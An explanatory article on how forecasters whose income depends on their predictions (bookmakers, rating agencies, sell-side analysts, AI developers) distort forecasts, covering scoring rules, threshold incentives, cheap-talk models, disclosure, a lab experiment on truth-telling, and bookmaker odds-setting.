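# When forecasts serve the forecaster's interests rather than accuracy

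## What an interested forecast is and how distortion is detected

A forecast is a published estimate of something its audience cannot yet observe, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, a company's profit next year, the likelihood that a borrower will default, or the damage a new AI system could do. An interested forecaster is a person or firm whose income depends on what they predict, regardless of whether the prediction proves right.

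A bookmaker quotes odds, which imply a probability for each result, and makes money when the people who accept those odds misjudge the event. A credit rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. A sell-side analyst publishes profit forecasts and advice on shares for the clients of a bank or broker, which may also hope to sell other services to the companies the analyst covers. An AI developer estimates what its own models can do and how dangerous they are, and then sells access to them.

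These forecasters make money in different ways. A bookmaker bets against its audience, so it earns what they lose. A rating agency collects its fee from the subject of the forecast, who wants a good grade. A bank's research business is often much smaller than another of its businesses, where a gloomy forecast can lose the bank a sale. A developer judges its own product and knows more about it than anyone who might object. The direction of the developer's incentive is also the least obvious, since it may want investors to think a model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless.

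A forecaster can have an interest in distorting a forecast without acting on it. Mehran and Stulz (2006), in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions*, define a conflict of interest as a situation in which one party to a transaction could gain by acting against the other, whether or not it does. A bank that cares about its reputation may hold its analysts to honest work. Customers may also expect inflated advice and discount it, in which case it does them little harm. Mehran and Stulz reviewed the research up to 2006, most of it on analysts, and found no consensus that investment banking business had systematically hurt the customers of financial firms.

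### Distortion and honest error

Distortion is the gap between the forecast that a forecaster publishes and its own best estimate. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, write it as f − E(x|s). Here f is the published forecast, x is the quantity in question, and E(x|s) is the value the forecaster expects, given the information s that it holds. The total error then splits into two parts:

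f − x = [f − E(x|s)] + [E(x|s) − x]

The left-hand bracket is the distortion. The right-hand one is the error that the forecaster would have made anyway by publishing what it believed.

Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn $100 million but publishes a forecast of $110 million, and the company then earns $115 million. The published forecast is off by $5 million, while an honest one would have been off by $15 million. Anyone judging by the outcome would call the published forecast good, even though the analyst did not believe it.

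An honest error is a wrong forecast that the forecaster believed, including one that came from sincere optimism. An engineer who has spent two years on a product may well overrate it, but an estimate that faithfully reports this opinion is not distorted. The engineer's interest may have helped to form the opinion, but the distinction between honest error and distortion matters in practice because a penalty for lying will not change a forecast that the forecaster believes.

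Meteorologists make a similar distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, used "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgement, and "quality" for the match between the forecast and the weather that followed. Outsiders can measure quality, but they have to infer consistency because they never see the forecaster's judgement.

This is why a wrong forecast does not by itself show distortion, and even a clear pattern of wrong forecasts may not. Marinovic and colleagues analysed forecasts of growth in US gross national product that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. Each forecaster combines what everybody knows with a private reading of the evidence. The researchers estimated that forecasters gave their private reading a weight of about 0.27, when it deserved about 0.13. Forecasters who compete for attention have a reason to exaggerate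 in this way, because a bold forecast that proves right stands out, and strategic models of forecasting work out such motives in detail. But the economists acknowledge that forecasters who overrated their own information would have produced the same figures.

When the forecast is a probability, a single outcome is even weaker evidence. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance expects a dry day three times in ten. Checking such forecasts requires a run of them. The usual standard is calibration, which means agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives rain a 20 per cent chance, it rains about one time in five.

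### The Brier score and the price of a false report

The most common mark for a probability forecast is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who were "playing the system", that is, choosing the forecast that would earn good marks over the one they believed. (His own version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those given here.)

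Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and consider what it can expect from four different reports.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The expected score for the honest report is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For a report of 90 per cent it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The q(1 − q) term reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the forecaster states what it believes. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one. Gneiting and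 Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Exaggerating by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average penalty, and exaggerating by twenty adds 0.04. On any one occasion, the exaggeration will probably look like skill. An event with a 70 per cent probability happens seven times in ten, and when it does, a forecaster who said 90 per cent receives a penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for one who honestly said 70 per cent.

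So a modest payment can buy a false report. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who must hold a ceremony either in the town park or in a private banquet hall, and who asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. To use invented figures, suppose that the town docks the forecaster's fee by $1,000 times the Brier score, and that the mayor rents the hall if the stated chance of rain is above 80 per cent. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent expects to lose about $12 more by stating 81 per cent than by reporting honestly, so any larger kickback makes the lie profitable. The mayor could offer extra pay to offset the kickback, but Boutilier shows that she cannot in general guarantee an honest report unless she knows how much the forecaster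 gains if she rents the hall.

### Four tests for distortion

Outsiders cannot observe a forecaster's best estimate, so researchers look for patterns that distortion would produce and honest error would not. They have four main ways of doing this, but none of them rules out every honest explanation.

The most direct way to detect distortion is to compare forecasts with outcomes. Bickel and Kim (2008) did this in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, using 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places. The Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell on 5.5 per cent of those occasions. If the forecasts had been calibrated, that figure would have fallen between about 18.5 and 21.5 per cent in 99 cases out of 100. Bickel and Kim point to the Channel's software. Forecasters change a verbal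 description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than setting the percentage directly. A program then makes the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fits the new words, and it appears to treat every chance of rain below about 30 per cent as more or less dry. The Channel could also have had a commercial motive for overstating the chance of rain, since viewers probably resent an unexpected soaking more than an umbrella they did not need. The forecasts were certainly miscalibrated, but that is almost no evidence of what motivated them.

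The same comparison can also clear a forecaster who is withholding information. Rain fell in about 21 per cent of the periods that Bickel and Kim examined, so a forecaster who said "21 per cent" every time would have been well calibrated but nearly useless. A rating agency that knew which borrowers in a group were shaky could likewise assign all of them the group's average risk and still look well calibrated. Opposite distortions can also cancel out in an average, if a forecaster is too favourable to the clients who pay it and too harsh on the rest. If the event is rare, the record may be too short to support any conclusion.

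Another approach is to compare forecasters who have the interest with forecasters who lack it. If both groups forecast the same events with similar tools, honest errors common to the trade should appear in both, and a difference between the groups suggests that the interest is the cause. It is hard, however, to find groups that differ in nothing else. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million forecasts from two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, and the government's National Weather Service. In The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the cooler half of the year, the average stated chance of rain was 24.8 per cent, and rain fell 21.6 per cent of the time. The government's average was 20.1 per cent, and rain fell 21.8 per cent of the time.

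The comparison gives little support for a commercial motive at the Channel, though it does not rule one out. CustomWeather, also a business, understated the chance of rain, giving 27.6 per cent on average when the true figure was 30.7. Both figures are higher than those for the other forecasters because its forecasts cover the whole day rather than twelve hours. In the warmer months the Channel's excess shrank to 0.6 of a percentage point. The government's average is partly an artefact, because the Weather Service does not display a chance of zero and seldom displays one of 10 per cent, so Bickel and colleagues counted its blanks as zero.

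Selection is a bigger problem in finance than in weather. Banks may hire people who are optimistic about shares, and optimistic people may prefer to work for banks, so bank analysts would be more optimistic than independent ones even if they all wrote exactly what they thought. The most convincing comparisons therefore come from cases where the interest changes for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's opinions, such as a new rule about who pays. A comparison will also miss distortion if the supposedly neutral group has an interest of its own or copies the other group's figures, because the two groups' forecasts will look alike.

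Comparing what one forecaster tells different audiences avoids the selection problem, because the forecaster's skill, tools and temperament stay the same. A sincerely optimistic analyst should be optimistic to everybody. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, looked for cases in which analysts publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to them were selling it. Fund managers sell for many reasons, so the researchers also looked at the managers' votes in competitions for the best analyst. Managers were more likely to vote for analysts with whom they showed this pattern more often, apparently to reward them. Among shares the analysts had publicly recommended, the ones these voters bought went on to outperform the ones they sold.

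This is good but indirect evidence that something passed between them, because the researchers saw the trades and votes but had to infer the conversation. Behaviour is an imperfect guide to belief. Mehran and Stulz note that analysts who sold shares from their own accounts while recommending them may have disbelieved their own advice or may just have needed the cash.

A forecaster who gives every audience the same distorted number will pass this test, and that may happen quite often. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys economic forecasters without publishing their names, partly so that they can say what they really think. In principle, one could compare their answers with their public forecasts. But Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often send the survey the figures they have already prepared to publish. Changing the figures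 takes effort, and a forecaster may not want the survey's editor to notice that they differ from the published ones.

Some estimates concern things that already exist, such as the smoke from a chimney or an AI model's score on an exam. A second party can check these by measuring the same thing independently, without waiting for an outcome. A single gap between the two figures may be due to chance. If the original figures repeatedly err in the direction that benefits whoever produced them, chance is an unlikely explanation, although a method chosen in good faith could also produce one-sided errors. This test is much weaker for forecasts of future events, because the second estimate is also just an opinion.

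Measuring the same thing twice is also harder than it sounds. Even with rain, Bickel and Kim had to drop eight of their original fifty places because the nearest weather station was more than 20 kilometres from the forecast area. For Valdez, Alaska, the station was 72 kilometres away and the elevation differed by more than 1,500 metres. With AI models, the problem is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. A developer that knows its model well may get a higher score than an outside tester with a few days and a plain set of instructions, and both may report their results truthfully.

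Agreement between two measurements can mislead as well. Two laboratories with the same faulty instrument will get the same wrong number. An outside tester may also have its own interest, particularly if the firm whose figures it checks chose it and pays it.

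## Why an interested forecaster departs from its best estimate

An interested forecaster usually stands to gain from forecasting a particular number and to lose from being wrong. In the simplest model, it gains k for each unit by which it raises the forecast and loses w times the squared error.

Call the best estimate m and the published forecast f. As with the Brier score, misreporting adds the squared gap to the expected penalty, here w(f − m)², so the forecaster chooses f to make this as large as possible:

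kf − w(f − m)²

Raising f by a small step brings in k per unit and costs 2w(f − m) per unit in extra expected penalties. At the honest report, where f = m, that cost is zero, so a little exaggeration always pays. The forecaster stops where the gain and the cost are equal:

f = m + k/(2w)

Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn $100 million, and the analyst's bank pays $1,000 for each extra million in the forecast but deducts $50 times the squared error, measured in millions. The distortion is 1,000/(2 × 50) = 10, so the analyst publishes $110 million. The analyst gains $10,000 from the exaggeration and adds $5,000 to the expected penalty.

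This distortion is the same whatever the analyst believes, so clients who know k and w can subtract $10 million and recover the best estimate. The analyst still cannot gain by being honest, because clients who expect exaggeration would read an honest forecast of $100 million as $90 million. The correction fails when clients do not know the incentives. If half of all analysts add $10 million and the other half add nothing, a client who subtracts $5 million from every forecast misses each analyst's best estimate by $5 million.

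Marinovic and colleagues analyse a more elaborate model in which the market rewards optimism. In this model, forecasters distort their forecasts more when their private information is better, and less when public information is better. If that is right, the best-informed forecasters may need the largest correction. But Marinovic and colleagues also cite a study by Fang and Yasuda, which found that analysts' personal reputations restrained them.

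### Thresholds

A threshold is a value at which an estimate triggers a duty. A forecaster can avoid the duty by reporting a value below the threshold. Suppose it gains a fixed amount V from any report below the threshold T, and its best estimate m is T or higher. Of the reports that avoid the duty, one just under T adds the least to the expected penalty, about w(m − T)². The forecaster gains overall from making that report if m exceeds T by less than √(V/w).

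With V = 1, w = 4 and T = 2, that margin is √(1/4) = 0.5, so the forecaster reports every best estimate from 2 up to 2.5 as just under 2.

| Best estimate | Expected cost of reporting just under 2 | Gain | Published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | no need to misreport | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2.1 | 0.04 | 1 | just under 2 |
| 2.4 | 0.64 | 1 | just under 2 |
| 2.6 | 1.44 | 1 | 2.6 |

Published reports will therefore cluster just under 2, with a gap between 2 and 2.5. Even an audience that knows V and w cannot undo this distortion, because a report of 1.99 could come from a forecaster who believes 1.99 or one who believes 2.4.

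The visible sign of this incentive is clustering. Pollution readings, for example, sometimes cluster just below a legal limit. This doesn't prove misreporting, because a factory owner who cleans up just enough to pass will also produce readings just below the limit, and they will be accurate. AI companies face the same kind of incentive when their safety policies attach duties to an estimated level of capability or risk.

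Heavier penalties reduce this distortion less than they reduce steady exaggeration. Quadrupling w cuts the steady exaggeration, k/(2w), to a quarter, but only halves the range of estimates that the forecaster hides below the threshold. In this example the forecaster publishes an estimate of 2.6 because the penalty rises steeply with the size of the error. If the penalty were capped below V, the forecaster would report every estimate as below the threshold.

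### When talk is free

In these examples the forecaster loses something when it makes errors. As w falls towards zero, k/(2w) grows without limit. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot check when it is made. An employer learns nothing from a job applicant's claim to be hard-working, because a lazy applicant would make the same claim. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can convey some information if the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough.

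In the standard example, a quantity x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster knows x, and the audience chooses a number as its action. The audience wants the action to equal x, while the forecaster wants it to equal x + b, where b is the forecaster's bias and is known to the audience. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the number it wants. For example, a military adviser may agree with the president that a graver threat calls for more spending, but always want to spend slightly more than the president does.

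Suppose b is 0.05. If the audience believed exact reports, a forecaster who knew that x was 0.35 would report 0.40. If the audience subtracted 0.05 from every report, the forecaster would add 0.10. In the earlier model, the rising penalty for error stopped this escalation, but nothing stops it here, so the audience can't infer x from an exact report.

Vague reports can remain credible. Suppose the forecaster reveals only whether x is low (below 0.133), medium (between 0.133 and 0.467) or high (above 0.467). The audience's best response is the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. A forecaster who knows that x is 0.10 might want an action of 0.15. The truthful report, "low", leads to an action 0.083 below what the forecaster wants, while "medium" would lead to one 0.15 above it, so the forecaster tells the truth.

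Each cut point must be where the forecaster is indifferent between two reports. When x is 0.133, the forecaster wants an action of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare derives the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three ranges with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the interval. A fourth will not fit, because even if the first range had no length, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. A smaller bias allows more ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the forecaster cannot convey anything.

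The audience in this model interprets every report correctly, and its actions are right on average. But it learns only a range, while the forecaster knows the exact value. The audience's root-mean-square error is about 0.126, two and a half times the bias that caused it.

The forecaster loses as well. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that the audience's remaining uncertainty adds the same amount to both sides' expected losses. In the example, the forecaster's expected loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting x exactly. A biased forecaster may therefore have good reason to want an outside check on its reports.

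Three ranges are the best outcome available with this bias, but the two sides may not reach it. If the audience ignores all reports, the forecaster has no reason to make them informative, so the audience is right to ignore them. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects some false statements in the original proof and confirms that the theorem holds.

A biased forecaster may be more credible when it compares options than when it says how good each one is. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing from the seller's praise for both goods, but the seller earns the same from either sale and so has no reason to lie about which is better. If the value of each good and the value of buying nothing are all equally likely to lie anywhere between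 0 and 1, naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer.

### When silence counts as bad news

Some claims rest on evidence that a firm can withhold but cannot fake, such as a certified test result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The central argument is that the audience treats silence as bad news, which forces firms to disclose.

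In a hypothetical market, products have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a dollar for each point they expect. If no firm publishes its score, buyers pay the average, $50. Any firm with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those firms publish, buyers know that a silent firm has a score of 50 or less, and they offer $25. Firms with scores above 25 then publish, the price for a silent firm's product falls to $12.50, and so on until only the firm with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing.

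The argument depends on several conditions, and small departures from them can leave many scores unpublished. If publication costs $10, for example, firms with scores below 20 stay silent. A firm with a score of 20 nets $10 if it publishes and also gets $10 if it stays silent, because the silent scores average 10 and buyers pay $10 for a silent product.

Buyers must also know that the firm has a result to disclose. If half of all firms never ran the test, firms with scores below about 41 stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from firms without one. A firm that runs ten tests and publishes only the best result has disclosed something true, but buyers will overrate the product unless they know about the other nine.

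The audience also has to notice when a result is withheld. If buyers pay $50 for any product without a published score, firms that score below 50 can hide their scores. And the audience must know which results count as bad news. An AI developer might want investors to see a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities and regulators to see a low one, so an unpublished score could be either high or low.

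Even when these conditions hold, the argument applies only to evidence that the audience can check. A firm can prove what a product scored last week but not that it sincerely expects the product to be safe next year. Most interested forecasts probably fall between the two extremes, because lying is possible but has some downside for the forecaster.

### Wanting to look well informed

A forecaster may misreport even if it does not care what the audience decides. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that wanting to look well informed pulls forecasts towards the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues set out the argument step by step.

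Everybody expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, but one forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 6 per cent. If the public and private evidence are equally reliable, the forecaster's best estimate is 4 per cent. An audience that trusts the forecaster to be honest can infer from a forecast of 4 per cent that the private evidence pointed to 6 per cent. When the growth figure comes out, the audience will judge the forecaster's skill by how close the private evidence was to it.

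The forecaster expects growth of 4 per cent, so it expects its private reading to look two points too high. It would prefer the audience to think the reading had been 4. It can give that impression by publishing 3 per cent, which is what an honest forecaster with a private reading of 4 would publish.

An audience that understands this will stop taking the forecast at face value. If the audience corrects for the shading, the forecaster has a reason to shade further, and exact reports stop being credible, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the stable outcome that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the forecaster can credibly reveal whether its private reading was above or below the consensus, but not by how much. Its forecasts no longer lean towards the consensus, but its desire to look like a good forecaster makes them less precise than honest ones.

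The pull towards the consensus depends on two assumptions. The first is that the public has a prior view, because otherwise the honest forecast would equal the forecaster's private reading. The second is that the forecaster is unsure of its own skill, because one that knows it is good has a reason to make bold forecasts, which suggest confidence.

A winner-take-all contest pushes forecasts in the other direction. The prize goes to whoever comes closest, and forecasters who tie share it. In the example, a forecast of 4 per cent has the best chance of being exactly right. Moving slightly above 4 barely reduces that chance, because the probability curve is flat at its peak, but even a small move further from the consensus of 2 reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. With very many contestants, Marinovic and colleagues' model implies a forecast of about 4.5 per cent.

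This exaggeration need not destroy information, because an audience that understands the contest can work backwards from 4.5 to the private reading of 6. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that judging forecasters only against each other might therefore produce more informative forecasts than judging each one's accuracy separately. In practice, forecasters probably feel both pressures, which cancel out only if they are equally strong.

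Unlike a payment for optimism, the pressures to exaggerate and to shade towards the consensus don't make forecasts too high or too low on average. An honest forecaster's errors are unrelated to its forecasts. If forecasters exaggerate, their high forecasts tend to be too high and their low ones too low, and if they shade towards the consensus, the reverse is true.

The evidence is mixed, though more of it points to exaggeration. The *Business Week* growth forecasts fit the contest model, since forecasters gave their private information roughly twice the weight it deserved. Marinovic and colleagues also cite two studies of financial analysts that found exaggeration and one, of share recommendations, consistent with herding. They themselves found that forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*. That is hard to reconcile with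 the contest model, because anonymous forecasters have no public prize to win.

Theorists also disagree about what happens as a reputation grows. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models advisers who become more cautious because their failures become more visible and more damaging. But Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Lamont in which older, more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds that the pull towards the consensus can disappear when the audience chooses which experts to use.

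### Truth-telling in the laboratory

These models assume that forecasters misreport whenever it benefits them. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested this assumption in a laboratory, where they could supply the private information themselves. They recruited 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan and assigned each the role of reporter or evaluator for 64 rounds.

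In each round the reporter received a ball from one of two equally likely urns. The ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the two colours were unrelated. The evaluator saw the reporter's message and the core, then estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned that fraction of a euro, and so wanted to appear well informed. Reporters had to choose a plan before seeing the shell. If the shell was blue they had to report blue, but if it was orange they could report either colour.

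In one version of the game, 80 per cent of the cores were blue. A reporter who saw an orange shell should still have put the probability of a blue core at 57 per cent, so claiming to have seen a blue shell was the better strategy. Given how the evaluators behaved, this lie raised the expected assessment by about 10 points out of 100. Experienced reporters nevertheless chose the truthful plan 37 per cent of the time. In the other version, only 60 per cent of the cores were blue, and telling the truth led to a slightly higher expected assessment than lying. Reporters chose the truthful plan 49 per cent of the time.

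About 30 per cent of the reporters told the truth in most rounds of both versions of the experiment, and 41 per cent mostly misreported in both. Only 15 per cent switched from mostly lying to mostly telling the truth when the incentives changed. The change moved behaviour in the predicted direction, but by much less than the theory implies. Meloso and colleagues stress how widespread the misreporting was, while the abstract of an earlier version of *Looking into Crystal Balls* gave more prominence to the truth-telling, and the figures are consistent with both descriptions.

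Consideration for the evaluator cannot fully explain the reporters' honesty. Meloso and colleagues ran further sessions in which 47 new reporters faced a computer program that treated every report as true. When 80 per cent of the cores were blue, reporters still chose the truthful plan about 34 per cent of the time, even though there was nobody to deceive. They suggest that some people dislike lying for its own sake, though some reporters may not have realised that lying was to their advantage.

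The human evaluators were not good at detecting lies. Reporters misreported more often when 80 per cent of the cores were blue, so whether a blue report matched the core was weaker evidence about the urn. Evaluators should have adjusted their estimates less in response, but they adjusted them more. After a blue report and an orange core, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30 per cent on average, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44 per cent. They seem to have assumed that accurate reports were honest and inaccurate ones were lies.

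The experiment's participants were individuals playing for at most a euro a round. Their choices show that some people will give up small sums to report truthfully, but not how many would do so with a bonus or a job at stake. A firm can also choose who prepares its forecasts, so it may issue dishonest forecasts even if many people are honest.

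## How bookmakers set odds for profit

Bookmakers back their forecasts with money, since a bookmaker that offers generous odds on a horse has to pay out at those odds if the horse wins. But slightly inaccurate odds can still earn a bookmaker more than accurate ones.

### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning $1 bet returns, including the stake. At odds of 4, a bettor who wins one time in four breaks even. The break-even probability is 1 divided by the odds.

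The break-even probabilities for one event add up to more than 100 per cent, because the bookmaker pays a little less than fair odds and keeps the difference. In the standard bet on American football, customers on either side risk $110 to win $100. A winner gets back $210, so the decimal odds are 1.91 and the break-even probability is 52.4 per cent. The probabilities for the two sides add up to 104.8 per cent, and bookmakers call the excess over 100 per cent the overround. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, found an average overround of 6.9 per cent in odds on 84,230 European soccer matches.

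The usual way to turn odds into a forecast is to divide each break-even probability by the sum of them all. In the football bet, this gives each side 50 per cent. This assumes that the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome. If it takes a bigger margin on outsiders, the extra margin inflates their calculated chances of winning.

### Balancing the money or maximising profit

On one common account, a bookmaker is a broker who wants the same profit whoever wins. Suppose customers have staked $800 on one tennis player and $200 on her opponent. To keep $50 in either case, the bookmaker would pay out $950, so it would offer odds of 950/800 = 1.19 on the first player and 950/200 = 4.75 on the second. With the bookmaker's margin removed, these odds give the first player an 80 per cent chance because she attracted 80 per cent of the money, so they would reflect the customers' opinion rather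 than the bookmaker's.

According to the rival account, the bookmaker estimates the probability of each outcome itself and sets whatever odds earn the most on average. It may lose heavily on one match, but it takes bets on thousands of matches and can expect its gains on others to offset the loss.

*The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) traces the idea that bookmakers balance the money bet on each side through academic papers from 1967 onwards, and rejects it. If bookmakers balanced the money, their profit margins would be steady, but the weekly margins of the three biggest sportsbooks in New York State swing widely, and one of them, BetMGM, lost money in a week of October 2024. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, by the economist Koleman Strumpf, reports similar swings in records seized by Brooklyn prosecutors. One large bookmaker often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about $500,000 of bets.

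Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, examined the question with a record of bets as well as prices, which earlier researchers had lacked. He published the study in 2004 as *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* It concerns bets against a point spread, or line. If the line is 3 points, people who back the favourite win their bets when the favourite wins by more than 3, and people who back the underdog win theirs when it does not. (If the margin is exactly 3, everybody gets a refund.)

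The data came from a contest that an online sportsbook ran during the 2001–02 National Football League season. Each of 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the line. They made 19,770 picks on 242 games, and in the median game almost two-thirds of the picks were on the same side. Favourites attracted 60.6 per cent of the picks overall, and away favourites attracted 68.2 per cent. The bookmaker knew which team was the favourite and where the game was, so it could have moved the line to even out the bets.

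The popular picks won less than half the time, with bets on home favourites winning 49.1 per cent and bets on away favourites 47.8 per cent. Levitt calculated that under the pattern as a whole, bettors would win 49.45 per cent of their bets, which raises the bookmaker's gross profit from $5.00 to $6.16 for every $110 staked. The extra risk is small, because a bookmaker with an imbalance of roughly this size on each of 250 games should have a losing season less than once a century.

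Levitt also checked the results of almost 5,000 games from 1980 to 2001, since one season might have been a fluke. Favourites beat the line at least half the time in only four of the 21 seasons. A bookmaker could honestly overrate favourites for a year or two, but it is harder to believe that the whole trade did so for two decades when bookmakers could see the results and had money at stake.

The contest picks were not ordinary wagers, and each counted the same, so they could not be used to detect a few professionals betting large sums on the unpopular side. Paul and Weinbach later used betting data from four sportsbooks over three basketball seasons in *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*. Favourites again drew a disproportionate share of the bets, and the share grew with the spread.

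This is strong evidence against the balanced book, but only weak evidence of distortion. A bookmaker that posted its honest best estimate and let people bet as they pleased would also end up with lopsided bets. This seems to have happened in a market that Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016) studied in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, using a bookmaker's own betting volumes. Customers bet on whether a soccer match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. In an average match, more than 80 per cent of the money was on more, probably because people prefer to cheer for goals, yet the odds on that side were not systematically worse. Flepp and colleagues suggest that customers could compare prices too easily for the bookmaker to exploit them.

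### How the commission limits the distortion

Suppose 60 per cent of the money on a football game is on the favourite. For every $110 staked, the bookmaker keeps the $110 if the bet loses and pays $100 in winnings if it wins. If L is the share of the money that loses on average, the bookmaker's average profit per $110 staked is 110L − 100(1 − L), or 210L − 100.

With an even line, half the money loses on average and the profit is $5.00. If the bookmaker moves the line so that the favourite beats it only 48 per cent of the time, the 60 per cent of the money bet on the favourite loses 52 per cent of the time, and the 40 per cent bet on the underdog loses 48 per cent of the time. The average share of the money that loses, L, is then 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.504, and the profit rises to $5.84.

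| Favourite's chance of beating the line | Bookmaker's profit per $110 staked | Average result of betting $110 on the underdog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | –$5.00 |
| 48% | $5.84 | –$0.80 |
| 47.6% | $6.00 | $0.00 |
| 46% | $6.68 | +$3.40 |

If bets on the favourite win 48 per cent of the time, bets on the underdog win 52 per cent, but a bettor needs to win 52.4 per cent to cover the commission. A bettor who knows that the line is wrong therefore can't profit from it, so the distortion can persist even if everybody knows about it.

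The profit in the last row is unlikely to persist. It depends on 60 per cent of the money staying on the favourite, but anyone could make $3.40 on average by betting $110 on the underdog. If such bets raised the underdog's share to 60 per cent, the bookmaker's profit would fall to $3.32, less than it would earn from an honest line.

The commission therefore limits the distortion, and a smaller commission allows less of it. If customers risked $102 to win $100, they would need to win only 50.5 per cent of their bets to break even, and the bookmaker could safely shift the chances by about half a percentage point instead of 2.4.

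The limit is not exact. Away favourites beat the line only 46.7 per cent of the time in the 21 seasons Levitt studied, so betting against all of them would have earned about $1.90 per $110 bet. The limit also depends on well-informed people being free to bet, but Hegarty and Whelan describe how Europe's retail bookmakers restrict or ban customers who win consistently or seem to be hunting for the best odds.

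### The favourite-longshot bias

In many betting markets, people who back unlikely winners lose more per dollar than people who back likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, sorted 252,690 possible bets on a home win, away win or draw by their estimated chance of success. A $1 bet returned 83 cents on average in the least likely tenth and 98 cents in the most likely tenth.

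*Market structure and prices in online betting markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026) treats odds as prices. Any firm with some freedom over its prices charges more to customers who are less sensitive to them, and people who back longshots are less sensitive. Whelan's summary of the paper gives the example of a match in which Manchester City have an 80 per cent chance of beating Burnley, and bettors' estimates differ from this by up to ten percentage points. City's keenest supporter puts their chance at 90 per cent and would accept odds of 1/0.9 = 1.11, when the fair odds are 1.25. Burnley's keenest supporter puts their chance at 30 per cent instead of 20 and would accept 3.33, when the fair odds are 5. Both overestimate their team's chance by ten points, but at these odds the City supporter would lose 11 per cent of the stake on average and the Burnley supporter 33 per cent.

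The 2023 version of the paper derives the odds that a bookmaker without competitors would choose. If opinions are spread evenly and the bookmaker has no costs, the best price is the geometric mean of the fair odds and the worst odds that the keenest supporter would accept. (The example ignores the draw.)

- **City:** √(1.25 × 1.11) = 1.18, which is 6 per cent below the fair odds.
- **Burnley:** √(5 × 3.33) = 4.08, which is 18 per cent below them.

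The usual conversion turns these odds into a 77.6 per cent chance for City and 22.4 per cent for Burnley. In this model, anyone who reads the odds as a forecast will underestimate City's chance, even though the bookmaker knows the true figures are 80 and 20 per cent and the public is right on average.

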